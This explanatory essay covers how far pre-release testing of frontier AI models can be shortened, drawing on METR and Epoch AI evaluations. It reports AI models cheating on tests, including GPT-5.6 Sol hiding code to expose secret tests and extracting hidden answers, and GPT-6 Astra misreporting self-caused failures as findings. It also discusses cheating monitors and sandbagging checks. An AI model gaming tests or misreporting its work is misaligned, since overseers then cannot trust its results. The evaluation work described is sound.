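# Which tests of an AI model before release can be shortened, and which cannot

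## What takes time when a model is tested before release

After training an AI model, a developer tests it, often with outside organisations, before deciding whether to release it. Tests of frontier models, the most capable of their time, include automated benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule), attempts to get past the model's safeguards, studies of people using the model, and long runs in which testers watch how it behaves. The developer reports the results in a system card, which also describes the model's capabilities and safeguards. Some tests come from external evaluators, such as the research organisations METR and Apollo Research, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

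External evaluators work within a testing window, which runs from their first access to the model until their results are due or the model is released. Some of their work finishes sooner with more staff or computing power. The rest has a minimum duration, the calendar time it would take even with unlimited staff and computing power.

### From a checkpoint to a decision

Testing starts from a checkpoint, a saved version of the model at one point in its training. Evaluators need access to it, and usually to more than the version customers will see. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint, a second version it calls "railfree", the model's raw written reasoning, and a guide to setting up OpenAI's software for running the model as an agent.

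The next step is elicitation, which means getting the model to show its full ability through prompts, tools and surrounding software. In its guidelines for this step, METR (2024) divides the tasks into a practice set and a test set. The team runs the model on the practice set, finds the most important causes of failure, fixes what it can and runs the model again. Many early failures have causes unrelated to ability, such as a bug that cuts off the task instructions or the model submitting an answer without checking it. The loop ends when those failures are gone and the team has dealt with every major type of failure, or with the top five if new types keep appearing. Each round has to wait for the one before, because the team can't see the next failure until it has fixed the current one.

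The team runs and scores the test set only after these steps. People read every run that did not get full marks, fix any bugs that caused failures, and repeat those runs. A companion protocol from METR (2024) adds a statistical check. If the confidence interval around the score still includes a danger threshold, the team reruns all the tasks until the interval lies below it, or treats the model as dangerous. METR intended the whole procedure to take a small team around a month. It wrote the guidelines before it had used them for a full evaluation, and called them informed guesses, but the order of the steps hardly depends on that, because a run has to happen before anyone can read it.

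Software can do part of the reading. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, in November 2025, a monitor built on another model screened 385 runs for cheating and flagged 27. Staff then read those 27, and METR counted 14 as real cheating. Interpreting runs can be harder than reading them. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, at which the model succeeds half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the same runs gave a time horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if the evaluators discard the cheating runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. More computers would have produced more runs, but someone would still have had to decide how to count them.

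If testers find a flaw, the developer fixes the model or its safeguards, and the testers repeat any tests the fix may have affected. Finally, the developer's managers weigh the results and decide whether to release the model. A report by outside testers may need separate approval. OpenAI's communications and legal staff, for example, had to approve METR's text before publication, though METR understood the review as a check for confidential material and changed none of its conclusions.

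Much of a testing window can be spent waiting, as in METR's evaluation of Codex-Max. METR got a first checkpoint on 4 November, sent OpenAI a list of questions on the 5th, and got a second checkpoint on the 7th. OpenAI answered the most critical questions on the 10th. METR learned on the 11th that the second checkpoint was the final one, and on the 12th that a bug might have affected it and that the tests should ideally be rerun. METR collected its published results on the final checkpoint after that notice and sent OpenAI a preliminary report on the 14th. The runs evidently fitted into a few days, and much of the remaining time went on finding out which model to test.

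### How far extra staff can help

A test can be parallelised, meaning split into parts that run at the same time, if no part needs another's result. Chemistry questions, for example, can run at the same time as coding tasks. But elicitation, test runs, grading and interpretation form a chain, because each step depends on the one before. The longest such chain in the whole process is its critical path. In the 1960s, the mathematician Ronald Graham worked out how these dependencies affect the time a group of processors takes to finish a shared set of tasks, and the same arithmetic applies to people.

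Let W be the total work in person-days, L the length of the critical path in days, and p the number of people. The team cannot finish before W/p days, since p people do at most p person-days of work a day. Nor can it finish before L days, since the chain allows no shortcut. For the upper limit, suppose that nobody sits idle while a task is ready to start. Then whenever the chain is held up, everyone must be busy with something else. There are at most W − L person-days of other work, so the hold-ups last (W − L)/p days at most. He, Guan and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding the Response Time of DAG Tasks Using Long Paths*, state the result as L + (W − L)/p, which is the same as W/p + L(1 − 1/p). The finishing time T therefore satisfies:

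max(W/p, L) ≤ T ≤ W/p + L(1 − 1/p)

Take an invented evaluation with 400 person-days of work and a critical path of 12 days.

| People | Work per person (days) | Shortest possible time (days) | Longest possible time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 31.4 |
| 50 | 8 | 12 | 19.8 |
| 100 | 4 | 12 | 15.9 |
| 400 | 1 | 12 | 13.0 |

Going from 20 people to 100 saves between 4 and 19 days. Going from 100 to 400 saves less than 4 more days and quadruples the payroll. With more than about 33 people (400 divided by 12), the length of the chain rather than the amount of work determines the minimum time.

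The upper limit often overestimates the time needed. In a small example from He and colleagues, two processors run six tasks with ten units of work and a longest path of six. The formula allows up to eight units of time, but a schedule takes seven because some of the other work runs at the same time as the longest path. Real testing teams can also take longer than the formula allows, because it treats all workers as interchangeable, and idle software engineers cannot take over a virologist's queue of biology transcripts.

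*Bounds for Certain Multiprocessing Anomalies* (Graham, 1966) showed that adding processors can even lengthen a schedule when they take tasks from a fixed priority list, because the extra processors may start minor tasks early and leave an important one waiting. By the paper's bound, going from 20 workers to 100 could make a job at most 19% longer. Adding people could not lengthen the job in the example above, where even the slowest schedule for 100 people is shorter than the fastest for 20.

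### Where a minimum duration comes from

L is an input to the formula, and four things make it long in pre-release testing: runs whose steps depend on each other, human learning and judgement, physical processes, and repair followed by retesting.

A language model writes its output in tokens, pieces of words, one after another. An agent, a model that works through a task with software tools, also has to see the result of each action before it chooses the next. The time of one run is therefore roughly

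run time = output tokens ÷ generation speed + time spent waiting on tools

If an agent takes 180 steps, writes 500 tokens at each, and generates 50 tokens a second, it spends 30 minutes writing. If each step also includes a ten-second tool call, waiting adds another 30 minutes. Doubling the generation speed would cut the run from an hour to 45 minutes, but running a second computer alongside would not shorten it. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) likewise includes tool calls and the reading and writing of files in its run times, and warns against comparing run times across different hardware.

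Only output tokens belong in the formula. Published totals are mostly input tokens, which the model rereads at every step and can process much faster than it produces output. In *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), a test in which coding agents prepare neuroscience data for reuse, one agent typically used 12 million tokens over 180 steps and took 56 minutes. Another used about twice as many tokens, 25 million over 340 steps, but took 62 minutes, only six more.

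Separate runs, by contrast, can be done at the same time, which shortens the total almost in proportion to the number running at once. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports 2,000 runs of one to eight minutes each, which finished in one to three hours with 50 running at a time. One after another, they would have taken 50 to 150 hours. Since the experimenters stopped any run at ten minutes, the whole set could finish in about ten minutes if all 2,000 runs started at once, though the model's provider may not allow that. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), each model was tested in 1,038 runs, up to 32 at a time, and most of the time was spent waiting for the provider's servers to respond.

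Adding people does not always shorten work that depends on human learning and judgement. An uplift trial compares how well people do a dangerous or demanding task with and without the model, and its participants need time to learn what the model is good for. Recruiting twice as many participants makes the result more precise but does not produce it sooner. Transcripts can be divided among more readers to save time, but a hard case still needs one person to think it through, or several to agree.

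A test that includes a physical process can't be finished faster than that process. Human cells in culture commonly take about a day to divide, so a laboratory exercise that depends on several rounds of growth takes days, however good the experimenter and the assistant are. A written test on the same biology avoids this wait but doesn't measure the same thing.

Repair and retesting are the hardest part to plan for, because nobody knows beforehand how many rounds they will take. When testers find a hole in a safeguard and engineers close it, the testers have to attack the new version, since the old result no longer describes the model that will be released. If a repair takes four days and a retest one, three rounds take fifteen days. A larger team may need fewer rounds because it finds more holes in each, but it still can't test a repair until the engineers have made it.

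### Rare failures need many runs, not many days

Catching a rare failure takes many runs, but not necessarily a long time. If a model fails with probability r on each run, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for r gives roughly r = 3/n. So a tester who sees no failure in n runs can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

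If a model complies with none of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a commonly used list, that puts its rate of compliance below about 0.6%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 runs without a failure. If each run lasts five minutes and 5,000 go at once, the 60 batches finish in five hours, although the bill covers 25,000 hours of running time.

Some questions need more runs than this. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) examines how well a clean result distinguishes a given failure rate from one half as high, the kind of improvement that safety reports often announce. By her formula, if the given rate is 1 in 100,000, it takes about 460,000 clean runs to shift the odds tenfold toward the lower rate. At the same pace, those runs would still finish within eight hours. Kaur also finds that current benchmarks are several orders of magnitude too small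 for rare, catastrophic harms. The shortfall is in computing budget and test material.

This arithmetic assumes that the runs are independent, which they may not be. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) looks at 456 agent runs in which one safety rule was never broken. If the runs are treated as independent, the upper bound on the violation rate is 0.66%. But they were repeats of only 114 tasks, and counting tasks instead of runs raises the bound to 2.6%. Developers' own figures can be even harder to interpret. Among the zero or near-zero results examined in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), OpenAI's came from repeated runs of a single task, while Anthropic's counted tasks with up to 30 attempts at each. Running each prompt too few times is also misleading. A prompt that triggers a failure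 one time in ten will pass three trials in a row 73% of the time. With three trials per prompt, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found no failures for 81.7% of prompt-model pairs, although the average failure rate was about 14%.

Even if tests establish that a model fails on at most 1 in 100,000 requests, it could still fail 10,000 times a day if it answers a billion requests a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate rarer failures without running more tests. The method estimates how likely each test prompt is to produce the bad output, even if it has not yet done so, and extends the trend among the riskiest prompts to larger numbers of prompts. In 86% of the paper's misuse tests, forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true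 risk. The method assumes that real users' requests resemble the test prompts.

None of this shortens testing for a failure that appears only after a month of use. Each of the 300,000 runs would have to last a month, so the test would take a month even if all of them ran at once.

### Preparing, shortening and cutting

When a developer's testing time falls, as press reports in 2025 said it had at OpenAI, the company may have prepared more in advance, run the same tests faster, or tested less. The number of days alone is not enough to tell which.

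Some of the work of testing a model can be done before the checkpoint exists. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) divides an evaluation into stages, two of which come before any run. The first is design, which includes writing the tasks, and the second settles the protocol, the scoring and the pilot runs. A team can finish most of this months ahead. METR hoped that a small team could do its elicitation in a month "once they're set up and experienced". Preparing early shortens the testing window but leaves the total effort the same, and the team has to guess what the next model will be like. METR had its task suite ready for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the highest of the three estimates fell well outside the range in which METR trusts that suite.

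A test is properly shortened, or compressed, when it takes fewer days but can still show everything it could before. Cutting a test also saves days, and can look the same from outside, but it loses some of what the test could show. In *A2Eval* (2026), a study of benchmarks for models that control robots, one large model took 412.9 hours to complete the full set on eight graphics processors and 89.4 hours to complete a smaller set chosen to cover the same abilities. Using the smaller set is a cut, though perhaps a sensible one. Ten times as many processors would have compressed the full set to about 41 hours, if the work divided evenly. *EarlyEval* (2026) makes a different kind of cut, using software that predicts partway through a run whether an agent will succeed and stops the run once the prediction's confidence is high enough. This may make little difference to a leaderboard score, but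 a safety tester would miss anything the agent would have done in the rest of the run.

According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), evaluators with three weeks or less usually have no time to design new methods, adapt old ones, build software suited to the model, or repeat tests that failed. That leaves basic prompting and existing benchmarks, which are enough to find obvious problems. The comparison assumes the same number of staff in short and long windows, so a longer window always means more hours of expert work, and we can't tell how much of the loss a bigger team could recover in the same three weeks. Evaluators could prepare some new methods and software beforehand and repeat failed tests in parallel, but they can adapt a method to the model's behavior only after observing it.

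## Automated benchmarks: thousands of questions at once

Automated benchmarks are the easiest tests to shorten, because no question depends on another and software can grade the answers. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions, and the model writes 20,000 tokens for each, including its reasoning, at 100 tokens a second. Each answer takes 200 seconds, so answering the questions one after another would take 23 days. With 2,000 parallel streams, each producing one answer at a time, the model would finish in five rounds, or about 17 minutes. With 10,000 streams it would finish in 200 seconds, and adding more streams would not reduce the time further.

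The number of streams hardly affects the bill. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens, so the 200 million tokens in the example would cost $8,000. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that customers can run the model 2.5 times as fast for double the price. This would cut each answer in the example to 80 seconds and the whole run on 2,000 streams to under seven minutes, for $16,000.

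Real answers vary in length, and the run isn't over until the longest one is finished. A single answer of 200,000 tokens would take 33 minutes, about twice as long as the whole set in the example. O'Shei (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran Fable 5.2 on nine sets of tasks. The model wrote 275 million tokens and took an average of 45 minutes per task. At least one task must have taken that long, so at that speed the work would have needed at least 45 minutes however many streams ran at once. Long agent tasks set a similar limit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives simulated times per computer-use task of about 40 minutes for GPT-6 Astra and 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

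### Asking fewer questions

When a full run takes 17 minutes, using fewer questions saves little time. It does save money, so a team can afford to test more often.

Evaluators can shorten a benchmark by dropping questions that give nearly the same information as others. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo et al., 2024) grouped questions that earlier models had tended to get right or wrong together, kept one from each group, and weighted it by the size of the group. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with about 14,000 questions, a hundred questions chosen this way estimated a model's full score to within about two percentage points on average. For a model that scores 70%, a hundred random questions would miss by nearly four points on average.

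Item response theory, a statistical method from the design of exams for people, puts the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions on the same scale. In a common version, a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here a is the question's discrimination, which measures how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is one half. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) explains that analysts estimate all the abilities and difficulties together from a table of which models answered which questions correctly. Evaluators can then compare models that answered different questions. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) stresses this advantage because new models arrive so often.

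The formula also shows which questions are most informative. The information an answer gives about θ is a²P(1 − P), which is largest when P is one half. With a = 1, the maximum is 0.25. If the question is three units too easy, P rises to 0.95 and the information falls to 0.045, so one well-matched question gives as much information as five or six of these easy ones. Adaptive testing therefore matches questions to the model's ability. After each answer, software updates its estimate of that ability and picks the question that would be most informative at that level. It stops when the estimate is precise enough.

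*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied the theory to eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models. For several of the benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen questions were enough, which cut the cost of evaluation by 97 to 99%.

Adaptive testing can take longer than asking every question, though. The software can't choose the second question until it has graded the first answer, so ten questions at 200 seconds each take 33 minutes. Asking all 10,000 questions on 2,000 parallel streams takes half as long, but costs $8,000 instead of $8. A team with plenty of computing power and few days left is better off asking the full set.

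Shrinking a benchmark also removes evidence. If a model refuses all of ten randomly sampled harmful requests, the result rules out only failure rates above about 26%, at 95% confidence. An adaptive test can give a tighter estimate from ten answers because it relies on the assumption that the new model's answers will follow the same pattern as earlier models' answers.

### Whether exam statistics suit AI models

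That assumption is easier to defend for people. An exam board can calibrate its questions on thousands of students, whereas there are far fewer AI models, and many are variants of one another. Costa (2026) reports in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* that simulations by Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, in *Can we trust item response theory for AI evaluation?* (2026), show that estimates for questions and rankings of models can become unstable when the sample of models is small, clustered or not normally distributed. For example, if ten versions of one base model share a blind spot, they can make a question look hard, although together they amount to little more than one observation.

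If every earlier model failed a question, their results show that it is hard but not how hard. A new frontier model that solves several such questions is clearly stronger than its predecessors, but the theory can't be used to estimate by how much. In safety testing, the more worrying case is a question that every earlier model passed. Adaptive software is unlikely to select it, so the test may miss a new model that would fail it.

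Conventional ways of fitting these statistics need a lot of computation and become numerically unstable on large datasets. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) offers a more stable algorithm, but it can't increase the number of independent models in the sample.

Evaluators use the theory anyway. Costa notes that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation combined it with fixed agent software and token budgets when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, in May 2026. There is good evidence for using the theory to estimate a benchmark's overall score from a subset of its questions, because the questions that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues selected recovered full scores with less error than random subsets of the same size. There is much less reason to trust it to find a new kind of failure.

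### What remains slow

Writing good questions takes far longer than running them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, says in its essay *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) that GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic job tasks, took the work of hundreds of experts and probably millions of dollars. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes working with 14 specialised data partners to make 206 tasks for GDPx, a benchmark of valuable specialist work such as chip design. Teams can do this work in advance, but the questions may not stay useful for long. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, and 100% on the security benchmark ExploitBench. OpenAI says these scores are at the limit of what the two tests can measure, so neither test could show that another model is stronger.

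Questions also need checking, and many benchmarks fall short. Mantell and Stewart (October 2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI had verified one benchmark, judged three others flawed, and had too little information to judge another four. Item response theory can help by flagging questions that weak models get right and strong ones get wrong. The answer key for these questions may be wrong, but someone who knows the subject still has to check.

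A question that a model saw in training may test its memory instead of its ability. Epoch AI's researchers worried about this with Slay the Spire, a strategy game nearly ten years old, so they also had models play its 2026 sequel. On the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its runs in the original and 35% in the sequel. Mantell and Stewart read the sequel results as a sign that the models weren't relying only on prior knowledge. But the sequel's hardest setting is easier than the original's, so the two win rates don't measure how much that knowledge helped.

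Replacing leaked or faulty questions makes it hard to compare new scores with old ones. Costa looked at seven models that METR had measured with two versions of its time-horizon test. On average, when the time horizon doubled on the old version, it grew by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. Evaluators can link two versions by running the same models on both, and they can do these runs in parallel, but Costa estimates that detecting a 10% change of scale would take roughly 23 to 31 shared models. The need for fresh questions also limits how early a team can prepare, because anything it publishes now may end up in the next model's training data.

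Software can grade an answer in seconds, but people have to decide the conditions under which the model answers. OpenAI's draft announcement of GPT-6 Astra listed a score of 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, and the published page later listed 99.99%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). OpenAI called such adjustments normal. The harness (the software and tools around the model) made a much larger difference. The Arc Prize Foundation, which created the benchmark, measured 99.9% with a particularly powerful harness and 63% with its standard one. This 37-point gap is many times the average error from cutting MMLU to a hundred questions. Finding the better harness is part of elicitation, which is done step by step.

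The benchmark must be run again for each new checkpoint. In the example, running all 10,000 questions on ten checkpoints would take less than three hours in total and cost $80,000. A team could save most of that money by using a small set of questions for the intermediate checkpoints and the full set for the one it plans to release.

### Epoch AI's hand-graded test

Fast automatic grading works best when answers are clearly right or wrong, and much real work has no such answers. Epoch AI argued in February 2026 that the need to run benchmarks quickly and regularly had limited them to "clean" tasks with definite endpoints. Later that year, it tested models on tasks from its own work and judged the results by the standards it sets for its staff.

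*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports an October round of tests in which six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got about as much background as a new employee, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. The score was the share of Epoch's requirements that the work met, with 100% meaning that Epoch could safely automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65% each.

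*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published in November, reports results for those two newer models and four others. None of the six met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

Epoch's Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched that score. Someone who saw only the index would have thought the two models were equals, and would not have known that both still fell short of what Epoch expects from its staff.

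An index number also does not show how a model fails. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 produced a chart too crowded to read easily, although the model had many examples of Epoch's style. In November, Hong found that models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings.

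Averages from so few tasks at one organisation are rough, and meeting 65% of the requirements doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automating the work, since they may have met the easier ones. The Remote Labor Index, a larger test of freelance projects, also found a wide gap between AI and professional work, though with older models. Human evaluators compare each piece of AI work with a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional on 15.8% of projects and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. The best agent at the benchmark's release managed 2.5%.

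Hong and colleagues say their evaluation takes more work than most standard benchmarks, but they don't give a grading time. With six models and 11 tasks, there are 66 pieces of work to grade. If each took an hour, one person would need more than eight working days. Eight people could finish in about one day, but it is difficult to find enough people who know the work well.

A model grader would avoid that problem, but Hong found that models rated their own output above better human work. A model grading the November round might well have passed work that Epoch's staff rejected.

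## METR's tests of AI agents from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's tasks for AI agents come with scoring software, so METR needs far less hand grading than Epoch AI did for its office-work tests. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the roughly 1,000 runs should in theory finish in about a day, but an evaluation still takes at least one to two weeks. METR spends the rest of that time getting the model to work properly before the runs and finding out afterwards what it did in them.

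### Four weeks with GPT-5

METR received its first checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and had preliminary results 22 days later, on 1 August. OpenAI released the model on 7 August. The blogger miclchen gives these dates in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* and quotes METR's statement that the evaluation took three weeks.

METR assessed whether GPT-5, or a somewhat better successor, could lead to catastrophe by automating AI research or by running on its own beyond human control. It concluded that this was very unlikely.

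To test an unreleased model, METR's engineers first set up access controls and debug any new behaviour in the connection to the developer's servers. The next step is elicitation, which includes choosing the software that lets the model act as an agent.

The agent then attempts every task in METR's suite six times. The suite had 170 tasks in 2025, which makes 1,020 attempts. They can all run at the same time, but METR often has to restart some because its infrastructure breaks or a task needs repair.

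After the runs, METR looks for cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. Software and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people check them and decide their scores. METR's *Progress Report* for summer 2025 says that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning found many cases of cheating. The review also helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose.

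METR also sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist", a set of questions whose answers could change how METR read its results. OpenAI's answers covered the model's expected capabilities, the pressures it faced in training and the best ways to elicit its abilities. A developer can answer such questions during the runs, but METR can't finish its argument without the answers.

Finally, OpenAI reviewed the text. Lucas Sato of METR later said that METR had removed details of the checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about the interim report it had shared with OpenAI on 1 August. He said that none of the removals affected the conclusions.

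| Work | Can METR parallelise it? | What it waits for |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up access | Very little | A checkpoint |
| Elicitation | Within a round, but not across rounds | The failures from the round before |
| Test runs | Yes, all at once | The finished agent software |
| Checking for cheating | Yes, until reviewers disagree | Completed runs |
| Questions to OpenAI | Yes, alongside the runs | OpenAI's staff |
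| Review before publication | Very little | A draft report |

More access can also mean more work. In Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, says greater access and better methods made the evaluation more meaningful than those of earlier models. Measuring a time horizon alone takes one to two weeks, so the reasoning review and the checklist probably took up part of the third week.

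### How METR computes a time horizon

METR starts by finding out how long each task takes skilled people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agent. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the length is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR typically collected about four attempts per task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurements and used an expert's estimate.

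METR then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people time t, α reflects the model's ability, and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When p is one half, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β).

METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. It also reports the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 26 minutes for GPT-5. These two figures imply that β was about 0.58, so each doubling of task length cut GPT-5's odds of success by about 44%. On this curve, the model would succeed on 86% of 15-minute tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks.

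The 95% confidence interval ran from 68 minutes to 281. Using more computing power to repeat the tasks would have narrowed it only a little, because repeated runs of the same task tend to have the same result. GPT-5 passed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours on every run, and failed another third on every run. In METR's data on 26 models, Nguyen and Fithian found that all runs had the same result in 83% of model-task pairs. If the runs had been independent, with the success rates METR's curve predicts, the figure would have been about 60%.

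A narrower interval requires more tasks, but *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 that take people between one and four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025.

Timing people on the tasks is the slowest part of METR's method, but it doesn't require the model. The longest tasks in METR's suite take people up to 30 hours. A 30-hour task takes one contractor almost four working days, and four attempts add up to 120 hours of paid work. METR had already timed people for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a paper from March 2025, four months before METR received GPT-5. It can reuse those times for every later model, so they don't make an evaluation take longer.

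Early preparation has drawbacks, though. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the topic of each task is public, so a developer could train a model for those topics, perhaps without meaning to. Any mistakes in the tasks also carry over from one evaluation to the next. When METR (2026) revised its suite in January, it removed 15 tasks and changed 53, mostly because instructions were confusing, cheating was easy or the scoring had errors. On the revised suite, GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by 55%, to 3 hours 34 minutes.

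In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) estimates that other reasonable rules for timing people could shift time horizons by a factor of more than 1.25. For example, METR leaves out failed human attempts because contractors often failed for irrelevant reasons. If it instead treated a failure after ten hours as evidence that the task takes more than ten, its estimates of task length would rise, and so would the models' time horizons.

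### Tasks that take people days or weeks

After the January 2026 revision, METR's suite had 228 tasks, 31 of which take people an estimated eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of these. A month later, METR's winter *Progress Report* (2026) called the new suite "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models already succeeded on nearly all of it. In May, METR added a warning to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

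Extending the suite is slow. If a new task takes a person four working weeks, four contractors who start together still need four weeks, and each one who fails leaves METR with one fewer completion time. Fifty such tasks, with four contractors each, would take about 15 person-years of contractor work, plus the time to design the tasks and test the scoring software.

Models also improve while METR builds the tasks. According to METR's January figures, the time horizon has doubled every 89 days among models released since 2024. At that rate, if a suite takes six months to build, new models' time horizons will be about four times as long by the time it is finished.

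If METR skipped the new tasks and extended the old curve, its estimates could be wrong. Nguyen and Fithian found that going from a time horizon of three minutes to 30 minutes was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The curve may have other flat or steep stretches at longer task lengths, and evaluators can't find those without running models on such tasks.

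One way to avoid the wait is to estimate human times instead of measuring them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November 2026, covers public models. It adds more open-ended tasks, as well as tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Estimating saves weeks of contractors' time, but any error in the estimates carries over to the time horizon.

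In July, METR (2026) proposed a measure of AI agents that uses money instead of hours. The "expenditure horizon" is the amount of spending at which humans and AI make the same progress on a problem. Evaluators find it by measuring how an agent's results improve with spending and estimating how much progress a little more human work would produce. People might then not need to complete a whole project, but someone would still have to study how people progress on it.

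Models can't yet take over designing the tests. In one task in the November update, they had to propose new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the proposals useful.

### MirrorCode and the 19-day run

MirrorCode, a benchmark Epoch AI developed with METR, doesn't need human completion times because it scores only whether a program works. Mantell and Stewart announced it on 26 June 2026. The model must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, but it can run the original and read the documentation and some example tests. To pass, the new program must produce exactly the same output as the original on every test, including tests the model never saw.

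Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Its version failed one of 2,001 tests, which Epoch AI counts as near-perfect. Epoch AI believes the same job would take an engineer between two and 17 weeks, a wide range that shows how uncertain estimates of human time are for tasks this long.

Opus 4.7 led at launch, solving 56% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, and no model solved any of the largest tasks. The programs are open source, so models may remember some of the code. But the models rebuilt several programs that had passed a check for memorisation and failed on some that hadn't, and Epoch AI concluded that memory did not dominate the results.

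One attempt at a large program lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. That is little money for an AI developer, but 19 days is almost as long as METR had between its first GPT-5 checkpoint and its preliminary results. Extra computers would not have shortened the attempt. If the developer had replaced the checkpoint on day 18, the attempt would have had to start again.

Epoch AI stops each attempt on its public leaderboard after seven days. The leaderboard has 30 tasks (15 programs, each in two programming languages), with three attempts at each. All 90 attempts can run at once, so the set takes at most a week. The limit cuts the test, because a model that would have finished on day 19 now counts as failing. Faster generation would compress the test instead, since the model could do more of the same work within the week.

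### GPT-5.6 Sol

On the day of MirrorCode's launch, METR also published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given METR access to the model and information about incidents inside the company. METR still couldn't produce a time horizon it trusted, because Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard agent software.

In one case, Sol's intermediate submissions contained code it had hidden there to reveal a task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. Software that only checks answers would have counted runs like these as successes.

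The estimate depended on how METR counted the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR normally scores a run in which the model cheated as a failure, because the run contains no honest success. But the model might also have been able to solve the task properly, and in that case the rule understates its ability. Leaving out such runs avoids guessing, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

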